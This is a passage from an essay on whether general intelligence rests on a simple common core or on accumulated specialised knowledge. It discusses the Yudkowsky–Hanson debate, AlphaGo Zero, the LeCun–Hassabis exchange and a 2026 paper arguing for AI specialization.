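Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that mental abilities share a powerful common core. He describes general intelligence as the ability to pursue goals efficiently across many domains, including new ones. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can study both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he also argues from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains evolved for problems such as making tools and outwitting each other, and much the same brains later designed spacecraft. Since evolution never selected anyone for designing spacecraft, the ability must have come from something more general.

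Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson thinks that capable minds consist mostly of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that progress comes from slowly adding more of them. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he compares "intelligence" to "betterness". Cars, schools and medicines have all become better, but nobody expects to find a single theory of betterness for improving them all at once. On his view, spacecraft also required centuries of accumulated knowledge, much of which people learned from one another.

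Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple design could quickly replace a large body of human knowledge. Hanson replied that computer science already had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. In his view, AlphaGo Zero added another such tool but didn't show that a few more would be enough for general intelligence.

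Hanson is right that success at board games is weak evidence about less orderly tasks. Go has short, exact rules, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. But AlphaGo Zero's success is still some evidence, because it learned without the Go knowledge that people had taken centuries to develop. It shows that a small learning method can produce a large amount of expert detail, at least when practice is easy to get.

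The two views imply different times for learning another skill. Suppose that each skill takes 1,000 hours to learn from nothing. Learning ten skills takes 10,000 hours if nothing carries over, but only 1,900 if 900 of the first 1,000 hours build something useful for every other skill. The results on chess lessons suggest that little carries over from chess to mathematics, which favours Hanson's view. Yudkowsky could answer that children already have the common core before their first lesson, so we shouldn't expect 25 hours of chess to improve it. AlphaZero's separate training doesn't help decide between the views, because its designers didn't let it reuse what it had learned.

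Other evidence also doesn't clearly favor either side. The general factor in benchmark scores could come from many small abilities or one large one. Legg's theorem on prediction rules out a simple core that can learn every complex sequence, but ordinary skills may not require that much. The world-model theorem doesn't determine whether a few rules could generate the probabilities in an agent's model or the agent has to learn each one. In the experiment with 20 states and five actions, a full model needs up to 1,900 separate probabilities.

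Moderate versions of both views can be true. An agent could have a fairly simple learning method and still depend on a vast store of detail for almost everything it does. It would lose its skills without the detail and couldn't acquire new ones without the learning method. The disagreement would then be about how much the method can achieve before the agent has accumulated the detail, which can't be settled by looking at chess.

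### Whether human generality is an illusion

So far, people have served as the example of general agents. But Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and was a chess prodigy, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

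*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) reports the exchange and defends LeCun's side. LeCun is a co-author, so the account is not neutral. The paper uses "universal" to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, as Legg and Hutter do. Hassabis meant that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains "extremely general" in this sense, but accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent.

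LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but he also gave a numerical argument. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2 to the power of a million possible patterns, or about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to every pattern, so there are 2 to the power of 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ such tasks. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ configurations, so it can perform only a negligible fraction of the tasks.

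The arithmetic is correct, but the argument would exclude every possible machine. Even a machine that used all 10⁹⁰ bits in the universe, an estimate Hibbard cites, could perform only a negligible fraction of the tasks. Nearly all of these tasks are also lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. Counting all the tasks equally makes the same assumption as the no-free-lunch theorems.

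Hassabis's definition is too broad, whereas LeCun's is too strict to count Kasparov as general. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary computer can run any program, so it seems to meet Hassabis's definition before it has learned anything. The definition therefore can't explain what Kasparov has that a suitably programmable machine lacks. A more useful standard would fall between the two and compare what agents can learn with realistic amounts of time, memory and practice.

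Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to argue that people are less adaptable than they think. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. They think he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people are bad at it. They conclude that we feel general because we can't perceive what we are unable to do.

This is a good argument against treating human performance as an upper limit but a poor one against human generality, which concerns how evenly success extends over different tasks. A person who learned a thousand games to a modest level would be very general even if a specialised program won every one of them. To show that people aren't general, Goldfeder and colleagues need to identify many important tasks that people can't learn at all. They mention echolocation, but that depends partly on the body. An agent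 that lacks the input channel for a task, such as suitable ears, may still be able to learn the task with an adapter.

They also argue that specialists will outperform generalists when resources are limited, because effort put into one task isn't available for another. Training on several tasks can even make a system worse at each of them. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. This is plausible for tasks with little in common, but less convincing when tasks share useful knowledge, because practice at one then makes another easier to learn. They accept that training on several tasks can help in such cases, and that a system that does both jobs could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts. With that exception, their argument allows for a successful generalist but predicts that it would have specialised parts.

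Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system can learn to outperform people at human tasks and to do useful tasks that people can't. This resembles Chollet's definition, and it would rightly distinguish Kasparov from Deep Blue by how quickly each learns. But they limit the additional tasks to those with "utility" and don't define that term. Two researchers could therefore time the same systems on different tasks and disagree about which one adapts faster.
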